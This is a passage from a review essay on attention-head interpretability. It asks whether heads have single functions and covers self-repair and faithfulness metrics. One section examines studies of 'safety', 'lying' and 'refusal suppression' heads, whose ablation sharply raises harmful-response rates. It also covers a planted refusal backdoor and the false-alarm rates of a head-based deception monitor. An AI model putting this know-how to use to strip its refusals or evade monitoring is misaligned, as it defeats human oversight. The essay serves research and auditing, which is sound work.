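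The next experiment, in Gemma and Qwen, changed the task but kept the prompt the same. The prompt asked about fact 1. Mohapatra and Bassett edited the activations at an early layer by adding the average difference between activations on prompts that ask about fact 2 and prompts that ask about fact 1. Both models then answered as if asked about fact 2 in all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers. Random edits of this kind had no such effect.

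The two later heads switched facts as well. To measure this, Mohapatra and Bassett changed each fact in turn and recorded how much each head's output moved in response. In Gemma, fact 2's share of the total response rose by 79 percentage points in one head and 97 in the other. In Qwen, it rose by 69 and 92 points.

This is a large change in what the heads respond to, but a single rule could produce it: fetch whichever fact the question asks about. Other heads switched too. On a scale where 1 is a complete switch, the median head in the late layers scored 0.93 in Gemma and 0.85 in Qwen. Most later heads may simply reflect which fact the earlier layers picked out. Restoring either selected head's original output reversed at most 1.6% of the edit's effect on the answer.

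### When the same output has a different effect

Mohapatra and Bassett also asked whether the connection between two heads depends on the task. For a given prompt, they nudged the earlier head in two directions, recorded the changes a_1 and a_2 in its output and the resulting changes b_1 and b_2 in the later head's output, and combined them into a linear map:

$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k\, a_k^{\top}}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}$$

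The researchers made one map before the edit that switches facts and another after it. They then changed a fact and used the maps to predict how the later head would respond to the change in the earlier head. If the connection doesn't depend on the task, the average of the two maps should predict about as well as the map for the current task.

The current task's map had 53.6% less squared error than the average in Gemma, but only 5.0% less in Qwen. The evidence that the connection between these two heads depends on the task is therefore strong in Gemma and weak in Qwen. The results were more similar across the models on a broader measure of how the selected components affect one another. The edit moved this measure closer to its usual pattern for the other question, reducing the squared distance by 93% in Gemma and 77% in Qwen.

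Mohapatra and Bassett ran the cleanest test on versions of Gemma and Qwen fine-tuned on graph tasks, asking the models whether two links were *both* present. The first link was absent, but they added to the output of the earlier of two heads the change that the link's presence would normally cause. The first link affects the answer only if the second is present. The later head's squared response was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, when the second link was present as when it was absent. They added the same change in both cases, so the earlier head's influence must have differed because of what happened after it, not because the head itself operated differently.

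### A rule that is hard to see in ordinary text

Inputs can change a great deal while the task stays the same. The best example is the head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends from a country to a foreign city, because its behaviour seems clear on constructed sentences and confusing elsewhere. Luger and colleagues call this attention pattern "same-set suppression". It held in 98% of their sentences about lists of five cities, when chance would give 20%. It also occurs with things other than cities. In one sentence, "Madrid" attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

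On ordinary text, many of the same-set suppression head's strongest examples didn't seem to fit its role. In one, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". But the passage was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". In the same-set suppression head's input, "a" therefore represented a different country from Ivory Coast.

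Luger and colleagues checked this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other place names. The attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other African countries was 0.27. The rule thus explains why Zambia gets so little attention, but not why Ivory Coast gets about three times as much as a typical African country.

An apparent exception can therefore be the head applying the same rule to information that isn't visible in the words. This is only one passage, though, and many of the head's other examples remain unexplained. On the evidence so far, "suppresses attention within a set" reliably describes what the head does on constructed sentences, but only part of what it does on ordinary text.

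### Different searches, overlapping heads

Researchers can also overestimate how much roles change if they search for the relevant heads separately in each task. "Contextual entrainment" is a model's tendency to repeat words from its context even when they are irrelevant. For example, "Tokyo" becomes more likely after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Niu and colleagues (2025) found heads whose removal reduces this tendency and argued that the set of heads largely depends on the relation, such as the one between a country and its capital.

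Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B for 19 relations in four families. For each relation, they trained a mask to find the 80 heads, out of 1,024, whose removal best restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They also searched for a single set of 80 heads using a mixture of all the relations. A recovery score of 1 means removing the heads undoes all the harm from the irrelevant sentence.

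| Heads removed | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 80 from the mixed search | 1.464 |
| 80 from the search on the same relation | 1.404 |
| 80 from the search on the same family | 1.306 |
| 80 from the family search, excluding the mixed set | 0.959 |
| 80 that the separate searches rarely found | 0.082 |

The shared set worked slightly better on average than sets chosen for each relation, and it did less damage to the model's ability to complete ordinary facts. But a set found for one relation still worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same family, and worst on those in other families.

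Zheng and Shi report that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the separate searches, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them. The average overlap is much better evidence. On average, the set for one relation had about 33 heads in common with the shared set, compared with about 6 expected by chance.

Different lists of heads are therefore weak evidence that different tasks use different mechanisms. If several heads do similar work, a search can pick some of them for one relation and others for the next. A shared list also doesn't show that each head on it performs only one operation. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that ablation shows which heads matter but not what algorithm they carry out. Recovery scores above 1 mean that removing these heads did more than undo the effect of the irrelevant sentence.

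The set of heads that retrieve information can change even within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) measured which heads do this as a model generates each token. Llama 3.1 8B used 238 different heads for retrieval over time, far more than the 20 or so in a typical fixed list. A head could still have a single function, because one that retrieves only one type of content would also be active for some tokens and not others.

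The answer can also depend on whether researchers measure a head's attention or the effect of that attention. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* distinguishes whether a head attends to a relation between words, whether the model relies on that attention, and whether more of it would improve the model's performance. One head in a small translation model attended strongly from an ambiguous word to its counterpart in the source sentence, in translations from English into each of four languages. But setting that attention anywhere from 1% to 99% made no clear difference to accuracy, perhaps because other heads did the same job.

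### Context-dependence without a second operation

Some heads are supposed to behave differently in every context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to measure this without choosing a task. They predict a head's output using only which tokens are present, ignoring their order. For each pair of tokens, they use the head's average attention over a large body of text, and for each attended token they use its average value vector. The difference between the real output z and the prediction then splits into two parts:

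$$z - \hat{z} = \sum_t (A_t - \hat{A}_t)\, v_t + \sum_t \hat{A}_t\, (v_t - \mu_t)$$

Here A_t is the head's attention to token t in this context, v_t is the token's value vector in this context, and Â_t and μ_t are the corresponding predictions based on averages. The first sum is large when the head attends to unusual places, and the second is large when the tokens it would normally attend to carry unusual information.

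Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how far their average output for each current token departed from what the usual word pairs predict. The top twenty included three induction heads and five name movers or backup name movers. Unusual attention accounted for more of the difference in the induction heads, while unusual information accounted for more of it in the name movers. Several previous-token and duplicate-token heads ranked near the bottom. A previous-token head attends to a different word in each sentence, but its average output over many sentences matches the prediction.

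A head with a single function can still have a high score. An induction head does, because its one rule depends on what came earlier in the text. Variation in a head's output is therefore poor evidence that the head performs several operations, unless we know how much variation a single rule would produce.

The same study gives a reason for caution about "function-vector heads" as a category. In Gemma 2 2B, Adler and colleagues selected ten heads for each of six tasks by how far their outputs departed from the prediction, and compared them with ten selected by patching, the usual method. The two sets had only two or three heads in common. Adding the patching set's average outputs to new prompts produced the correct capital city 91% of the time, compared with 1% for the other set. For translation into French, the patching set never worked, while the other set worked 38% of the time. Head 14.0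 ranked first by patching in all six tasks, so at least one head's contribution was stable by that measure. Wang used another selection method, so writers and cancellers may not occur in the same proportions among heads chosen in other ways.

### Separating a changed role from a changed operation

An experiment on head 11.4 could first vary the task and the form of the answer separately. For example, the model could choose antonyms by answering A or B, and label pairs of numbers with ordinary words. If the sign of the head's effect changes with the form of the answer, the reversal on antonyms probably comes from how the head's output affects different words. If the sign changes with the task, the cause is either the head's input or how later layers respond.

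Researchers could then separate those two causes by recording the head's output on one task and inserting it on the other. Mohapatra and Bassett's experiment with two links did something similar. If the same vector helps on one task and hurts on the other, the change happens after the head. If it has the same effect on both, the head must normally be writing something different on each task.

Even then, the head might be writing something different because it is applying the same rule to new content. A double dissociation wouldn't settle whether the head has one rule or several. Suppose a researcher deletes the part of an induction head's QK circuit that matches "dog", and separately the part that matches "cat". Each deletion might impair the head only on that word, even though the head applies the same operation to both.

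A better test is whether a rule for the head generalises from one task to another. Researchers would use data from the first task alone to write a rule for where the head attends and what it writes. They would then apply this rule to the head's actual inputs from the second task and check whether it predicts the head's attention and output as well as a rule fitted to that task does. They need the actual inputs because, as the Zambia example shows, the words alone may not reveal what the head is responding to. If the first rule does nearly as well as the second, the head has one operation with two roles. If it fails, and the researchers can also remove the head's behaviour on either task without affecting its behaviour on the other, there is a good case for two operations.

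A description of what the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium write would probably pass this test, but "attend to repeated names", as a description of their attention, would fail. The description of the line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would probably fail on both output and attention, because a rule about line breaks would not predict that the head links the two halves of 1776. Mohapatra and Bassett suggest a related next step for their own heads, finding out whether a shared head uses different features in different tasks or the same features with different effects.

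## Heads labelled for refusal, truthfulness and deception

The labels "safety head" and "lying head" mean that a head matters when the model refuses a harmful request or gives a false answer. They describe task roles at best, rather than a rule as "induction head" does. Most of the evidence for such labels comes from interfering with a head and watching one behaviour change.

### Truthfulness in LLaMA-7B

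In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues looked for heads connected with truthfulness in LLaMA-7B. For each head, they trained a linear probe to tell from the head's output whether an answer was true, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The best probe was right on 83.3% of held-out answers, while many were no better than chance. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes in the direction associated with true answers while the model wrote its answers.

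Shifting the selected heads raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%. The direction of the shift matters, since random directions raised the score only to 31.2%. Selecting heads also helped, since shifting every head gave 35.4% at best.

However, the intervention says little about what the heads normally do. Write z_h for head h's output before its output matrix, θ_h for the "true" direction, σ_h for the usual spread of activations along it, and α for the strength of the shift. With S for the chosen heads in a layer, the residual stream after attention becomes

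$$x' = x + \sum_h W_O^h z_h + \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \sigma_h W_O^h \theta_h$$

The last term is the same for every text, and Li and colleagues note that it can be built into the model as a constant. Any component that wrote this vector would have the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to the direction, and the probes show that the heads' outputs contain information about truth. Neither result shows that these heads' function is to make the model truthful, and Li and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism.

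The intervention had a harmful side effect that did not show up on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 35.7% to 40.2%, but on ordinary web text, the shift that produced the 42.3% score raised the model's loss from 2.16 to 2.41.

### Instructions to lie

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true. With its standard instructions, the model judged 96.2% of statements about science correctly. When they told it to lie, it got 4.4% right, which is far below chance, so it was presumably working out the right answer and then reversing it.

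To find where this happens, they patched attention outputs from honest runs into lying ones. Patching every head in five neighbouring layers raised accuracy to 64%. They then left out one head at a time, testing on 50 statements, and kept the 46 heads whose omission lowered accuracy. Patching only these heads, 0.9% of the model's total, raised accuracy on all the science statements to 83.0%. The selection was fairly loose, because one changed answer among the 50 could put a head on the list.

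Patching the same heads had uneven results on other topics. It gave 72.1% accuracy on statements about companies but 40.2% on inventions, where the honest model scored 81.1%. With a differently worded instruction to lie, the patched model did at least as well as the honest one on three topics.

The patch may also insert the right answer along with honesty, because its activations come from an honest run on the same statement. A head that only passes the model's verdict to the final position would then count as a "lying head", even though it would do the same thing when the model tells the truth.

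Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, went further, arguing that lying depends on dedicated components. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they selected heads one at a time, each time adding the head whose removal most reduced lying on instruction. With 12 of its 1,024 heads removed, the model told to lie gave wrong answers only about as often as it did without that instruction.

We would expect this result if the heads carried instructions of any kind, because without them the model would answer as if it had received no instruction. Huan and colleagues found that, in layers 11 and 12, the tokens just before the answer attend to words such as "lie". They also compared lying with truth-telling and found that the computation at these tokens mattered much less for true answers. But that comparison covered whole MLP and attention blocks, and a plain question contains no special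 instruction for the heads to carry. A better control would remove the same 12 heads when the model has been told to answer in French or to give an antonym.

*Representations in Motion* (2026) patched heads one at a time in another lying task and found the largest effects in layers 13 to 15. Huan and colleagues also found important heads in layers 13 and 15, but the agreement is weak because three layers of their Llama model contain 96 heads, and layer 13 in one model needn't do the same thing as layer 13 in another.

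A model that gives a wrong answer because it was instructed to is also a poor stand-in for one that deceives on its own initiative. Huan and colleagues studied a sales agent with a reason to mislead its customer, but they influenced it by adding vectors to the residual stream, not by removing the 12 heads. *Representations in Motion* includes role-play prompts that give a model a strong incentive to lie without telling it to, and tracks how the model's activations change from layer to layer. Both cases are closer to what safety auditors would want to know about, but neither result yet supports calling a particular head a "deception head".

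### Two rankings of refusal heads

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, ranked the heads of Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b by their importance for refusing harmful requests. For a request q, a head's score is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the head:

$$S_h(q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid q)\,\|\,p_{-h}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

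A second version of the score compares the model's activations over a whole set of requests. Disabling the highest-scoring head for each request raised Llama's rate of harmful responses from 4% to 64%. The researchers also disabled each of the 1,024 heads on its own, and in most cases this made almost no difference.

The score measures how much the predictions change, but not in which direction. Zhou and colleagues reason that if a model nearly always refuses, any change is probably towards complying. The change could also be towards nonsense, which they sometimes saw when they disabled larger groups of heads.

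They disabled heads either by making them attend evenly to all earlier tokens or by shrinking their outputs almost to zero. The two methods produced top-ten lists of heads that barely overlapped. Two random lists of ten would share a head only about 9% of the time, so even a small overlap may not be chance. Over whole datasets, evening out attention greatly weakened refusals, while shrinking outputs had almost no effect.

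Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads work by extracting important information from the request, and suggest that shrinking a head's output can fail to reveal its importance because the model has redundant parts. But a head that attends evenly to everything still writes a vector, and later layers may rarely have received one like it. Some of the damage could come from this unusual vector rather than from the loss of the head's normal contribution.

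The paper's most informative experiment on what the label means replaced the chat model's attention weights with those of the base model, which had not yet had safety training. The hybrid refused almost as reliably as the chat model, so the heads had learned most of what they contribute before safety training. They may well follow a general rule that the model later learned to use for refusal, in which case "safety" describes one use of the rule.

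Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads in four chat models, including Llama-2-7b-chat, by a different method. They started from the "refusal direction" r, the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Each head's score is the length of its output o_h along that direction:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

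In Llama-2, a few heads ranked near the top for each of 50 harmful prompts. Most were in the middle and upper layers, but Huang and colleagues note that the heads Zhou and colleagues found were mainly in early layers.

Both rankings could be right if they identify heads at different stages of the same process. An early head might help the model recognise a harmful request, and a later one might turn that recognition into a refusal. Disabling either would affect refusal, but only the later head has to write along the refusal direction. If so, the label "safety head" covers heads that perform different operations, and an auditor who used only one ranking would miss heads found by the other.

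Another problem is that the second score takes an absolute value, so a head that writes strongly against refusal scores as highly as one that writes strongly in favour of it. The list could therefore contain heads with opposite effects.

### Is refusal concentrated in heads at all?

In *SafeSeek* (2026), Yu, Fu and colleagues used an optimiser to choose which components to label. They used 100 examples to train on/off masks for the heads and MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with a penalty for large circuits. In the Llama model, the circuit contained 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised harmful responses from 0.8% to 96.9%, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on a separate benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents.

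Heads were the less efficient part of this circuit. When Yu and colleagues allowed only heads, the search selected 8.89% of them, but removing these raised harmful responses only to 60.2%. It also lowered the MMLU score by 10.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the mixed circuit. Removing a circuit made only of neurons had about the same effect as removing the mixed one and lowered MMLU by the same amount. This can't be seen in studies that rank only heads, because some heads will rank highest even if most of the mechanism is elsewhere.

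Removing the safety circuit lowers the MMLU score by about 8%, so Yu and colleagues' description of it as structurally distinct from the parts responsible for general ability seems too strong. Their evidence is better for a backdoor they planted, in which a trigger phrase made the model refuse ordinary requests. Removing a set of heads reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 6.6% and lowered the MMLU score by only 0.7 points. A narrow behaviour added by fine-tuning may be much easier to isolate than refusals in general.

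They also report that a circuit with about 0.3% of the Llama model's heads and 1.4% of its neurons is enough to maintain safety, because it produced no harmful responses. But a circuit this small would also produce none if it wrote gibberish. To show that it is sufficient for refusal, one would have to count its refusals and check that it still answers harmless requests.

Training also affects how concentrated refusal is in a few heads. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their four models on refusals while randomly switching off half the heads, so that the models couldn't rely on any small group. They left all heads on for ordinary instructions. Afterwards, harmful responses rose much more slowly as they disabled the top-ranked heads. In three of the models, adversarial prompts that had succeeded between 38% and 100% of the time now succeeded at most 2% of the time. In the fourth, Qwen2, they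 still succeeded up to 21% of the time.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from switching off heads, because the paper's tables compare the new models with the originals rather than with models that had the same extra training with every head on. Still, if a short round of fine-tuning can spread refusal over more heads, a list of safety heads applies only to the version of the model that researchers tested.

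### Heads that seem to suppress refusal

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Some identify a request as harmful in that thinking but still comply. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from a model's final-layer activations. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which are a fixed template marking the end of the thinking.

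They then ran the probe on each head's separate contribution at these tokens. A small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, strongly lowered the score, and the researchers named them "refusal suppression heads". Scaling down about 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. Without this change, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful responses to 31% and 32% of the requests in one of the benchmarks.

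The intervention confirms that these heads affect behaviour, but the label depends on a probe that could have learned to recognise the subject of the conversation as well as the intention to refuse. Its examples of refusal came from a collection of harmful requests, while its examples of normal answers came from ordinary chats. The result is also consistent with a head that helps the model start answering any request. Scaling down such a head would reduce harmful answers but also impair harmless ones. The label would then be too narrow, as "negative name mover" was for head 10.7 in GPT-2 small.

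Yin and colleagues warn that the activations they ablate may also serve other tasks, that models can partly compensate for missing heads, and that removing many heads can make the output collapse. They prefer to fine-tune on the 700 examples with the largest drop in refusal score, which reduced harmful responses on the same benchmark to between 3% and 5%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by a point or less. This suggests that the drop in refusal score is useful for choosing training data, whether or not "refusal suppression" correctly describes the heads.

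### Controls and side effects

| Study | Text behind the label | Comparison | Tests of other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | True and false answers to TruthfulQA | Random directions; all heads together | Web text, MMLU and two sets of factual questions |
| Campbell and colleagues | 50 true/false statements, with instructions to lie | All heads in the same five layers | None in the main results |
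| Zhou and colleagues | Harmful requests | Every head, one at a time | Five language and reasoning tasks, with little loss |
| Huan and colleagues | Factual questions, with instructions to lie | Honest answers, for whole blocks only | MMLU, but for added vectors and not for removed heads |
| Huang and colleagues | 50 harmful requests | Models before and after extra training | Seven benchmarks, but only after the extra training |
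| Yin and colleagues | Harmful requests and ordinary chats | Different numbers of heads | Two benchmarks, but only after fine-tuning |
| Yu and colleagues | 100 examples from a safety dataset | Neurons only; heads only | Mathematics, knowledge and common sense, with the circuit removed |

When researchers remove or turn down a group of heads, a useful comparison is to do the same to a random group of the same size, preferably from the same layers. Without it, we can't tell how much of the effect comes from losing those particular heads and how much from damaging the model. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a study by Basile and colleagues that made this comparison. Turning down 32 heads associated with toxic language reduced toxic outputs by 34% to 51%, much more than turning down random heads did.

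Even a good control doesn't show what the heads do on the full distribution. The web-text test by Li and colleagues measured the effect of a shift on the model's predictions, and the other studies in the table used benchmarks. A benchmark score can show that removing a head hurts performance somewhat, but not which rule the head follows. Finding the rule would require studying the head's attention and output on ordinary text, as in the study of head 10.7.

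Heads labelled for refusal should also be tested on harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Huang and colleagues ran such a test after their extra training and found that refusals changed little, rising from 79% to 81% in Llama-2 and falling from 63% to 60% in Llama-3. Repeating the test with the labelled heads disabled would help show whether those heads respond to harmful intent or just to alarming words.

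## How an audit should state and test a claim about a labelled head

In an audit, "refusal head" could mean that the head was active when the model refused, or that the model would never refuse without it. The second claim needs much more evidence, and a reader can't tell from the label alone which one the auditor tested.

### Seven claims behind one label

The table lists what an auditor might mean, roughly from the weakest claim to the strongest.

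| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The head is active during the behaviour | Recordings of its attention and output on examples of the behaviour |
| It contributes to the behaviour on a stated dataset | Patching or ablation on that dataset, compared with the same intervention on random heads |
| It is necessary there | An ablation that stops the behaviour and leaves the model coherent |
| It is sufficient there | The behaviour survives when the auditor ablates everything except the head and a stated set of other components |
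| It does nothing else | A random sample of its activity on ordinary text |
| Its role holds on other inputs | The same tests on data that nobody used to choose the label |
| No other component does the job | A search for alternatives, including components that matter only once the head is gone |

A stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. If either of two heads can produce a refusal by itself, each is sufficient but neither is necessary. A head could also respond only to harmful requests, yet have no effect on the answer because later layers don't use its output.

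What an auditor needs to show about a head depends on how the claim will be used. For a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the head is active, the head needs to be active in most cases of the behaviour and rarely otherwise. It doesn't have to contribute to the behaviour, as long as its activity reliably accompanies it. For an edit that removes the head to stop the behaviour, the auditor needs to show that the head is necessary for the behaviour and that removing it has only small side effects. The head can have other jobs if they are unimportant, other components cover them, or the edit removes only the output directions that produce the unwanted behaviour. To explain a single incident, it is enough to show that the head contributed to the behaviour on that prompt.

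The most demanding use of a head's label is to conclude that a model lacks a behaviour because the labelled head is inactive or gone. This conclusion requires that no other component produces the behaviour on any input the model might receive.

Only the monitor depends directly on the assumption that each head has a single function, and the edit depends on a weaker version of it. The conclusion that a behaviour is absent depends on the converse assumption, that each function has a single head. That conclusion would be no safer if every head did exactly one thing, because two heads could do the same thing.

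### Reverse inference

In neuroscience, reverse inference means inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack found the practice widespread in brain-imaging papers. In one study, for example, a region called the dorsal striatum became active when people punished others who had cheated them in an economic game. The researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding, because other studies had found activity in that region during rewards.

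The inference isn't logically valid unless the region is active only when the process is. It can still provide evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount. With X for the process and Z for activity in the region,

$$P(X \mid Z) = \frac{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z \mid X)\,P(X) + P(Z \mid \text{not } X)\,P(\text{not } X)}$$

Poldrack tried this on Broca's area, which textbooks associate with language, using a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. The region was active in 19% of the comparisons that involved language and 8% of those that didn't, so activity there multiplies the odds that language is involved by 2.3. Someone who started out 50% confident that language was involved should end up 69% confident, which is a fairly weak result for one of the best-known labels in neuroscience. People have kept making this kind of inference anyway. In 2011 Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote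 to *The New York Times* to object to an article that had inferred a single emotion from activity in the insula, a region that is active in many mental states.

The same calculation works for a head. Suppose that a model processes 100,000 contexts and deceives someone in 100 of them. A "deception head" is active in 90 of those and in 2% of the other 99,900, which is 1,998. The monitor raises 2,088 alarms, and

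$$P(\text{deception} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{90}{90 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.3\%$$

This head is far more selective than Broca's area, since finding it active multiplies the odds of deception by 45. Most of the alarms are still false because deception is rare. A test set with 100 deceptive and 100 honest contexts would hide this problem. It would produce about 90 correct alarms and two false ones, so about 98% of the alarms would be correct.

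To be useful by itself, the head has to be almost silent when nothing is wrong:

| Share of other contexts in which the head is active | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

A head belongs in the top row even if its second function appears in only one context out of fifty. The line-width head in Claude Haiku 3.5 would be a very poor monitor for line breaks because it is also active on years and split words.

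### When removing a head changes nothing

If an auditor removes a head and the behaviour stays the same, concluding that the head is irrelevant is often a mistake, because later components can compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. They were surprised to see this in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

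The backup name movers in GPT-2 small are the standard example. Removing the three name movers does little harm because the backups take over. But Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can look identical in every test of single components on the intact model. They can be told apart only after the main heads are gone. For each candidate head u, the researchers therefore measure the effect of removing it twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the set S of main heads:

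$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here z₀ is the intact model's logits, z with heads in its subscript is the logits after removing those heads, and 𝓔 is the size of the resulting change in predictions. Growth should be high for a backup head and zero for an irrelevant one.

Ranking heads by growth placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the 94% figure to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is damaged. The method takes little enough compute for an audit, but the auditor must already know the main heads.

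Self-repair also happens on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's own direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. This compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the amount lost. Part of it came from the way models rescale the residual stream before computing logits, rather than from other heads or neurons. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. By a rough estimate, this made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

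Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than it sounds. A few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out even if ablation underestimates them. This reassures an auditor who wants a list of important heads, but not one who wants to show that a head is unimportant or that a behaviour is gone.

### Backups and counterweights

What an ablation shows depends on why the model compensates. If a backup takes over, more than one component can do the job. But sometimes a component that was working against the head just does less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in the Mary and John task to the two negative name movers. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads' copy suppression weakens. The ablation then understates how much the name movers contributed, but the negative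 heads haven't taken over their job.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, a judgement that depends heavily on one or two neurons in each model. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (intact) through 0 (removed) to −1 (replaced by the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much other directions in the weights contributed to the verdict. For a direction r, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

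$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A direction with negative γ opposes the signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. Of 81 directions, 52 behaved like this and 16 reinforced the signal. A backup that stays inactive until some point would produce a bend instead of a straight line.

The 81 directions aren't a random sample, because the researchers chose ones that write words related to truth or falsity. Rushing and Nanda had concluded that self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation, and there is some evidence that it involves a mixture of processes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backups' contribution grew while copy suppression fell almost to zero, so both processes seem to operate in one model.

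Even if counterweights are only part of the explanation, the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues show that setting an activation to zero, replacing it with an average and replacing it with a value from another prompt change λ by different amounts, and that these amounts vary between prompts. Two auditors who both say they "ablated" a component may therefore have done quite different things to it.

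An auditor who finds no effect should therefore write that the model didn't need the head on those inputs, and state what they substituted for the head's output. To test the claim further, the auditor should remove the head together with its likely backups. The label "backup" also describes only a head's role on a particular task. Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name movers can be seen moving names on more general text, even without ablation.

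### Why a faithfulness score isn't a property of the circuit

To test whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, researchers ablate the rest of the model and measure how much of the behaviour survives. They call this measurement a faithfulness score. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the Mary and John circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines how much this score depends on the method.

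Wang and colleagues ablated whole components at specific token positions, replacing their outputs with averages. Miller and colleagues got higher scores when they ablated connections between components instead, and lower scores when they ablated at every position. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating specific connections at specific positions, which best matches the original hypothesis, gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

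Scores also varied between sentences, with the middle half of scores spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others. An audit should report the spread and the worst cases along with the average.

None of these methods is correct in general, because the choice of ablation partly determines what counts as the task. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One connection carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting it to zero breaks the model, which suggests that the connection belongs to the circuit, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, which suggests that it doesn't. Similarly, studying how GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next requires a different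 ablation from studying how it predicts which name. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a more extreme case in MLP neurons, where zeroing and resampling gave completely conflicting results about which neurons mattered.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a fixed method, more than one circuit can pass the test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks so small that researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour with no errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

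Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models, using tokens from different frequency ranges. Connections found with one range also worked on the others, even though the circuits for rare and common tokens looked different. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. A head's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that it does nothing for the behaviour, since the search may have found an equivalent route instead.

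Such differences show up only if the test is strict. Keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, as many studies do, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the connections the search selected.

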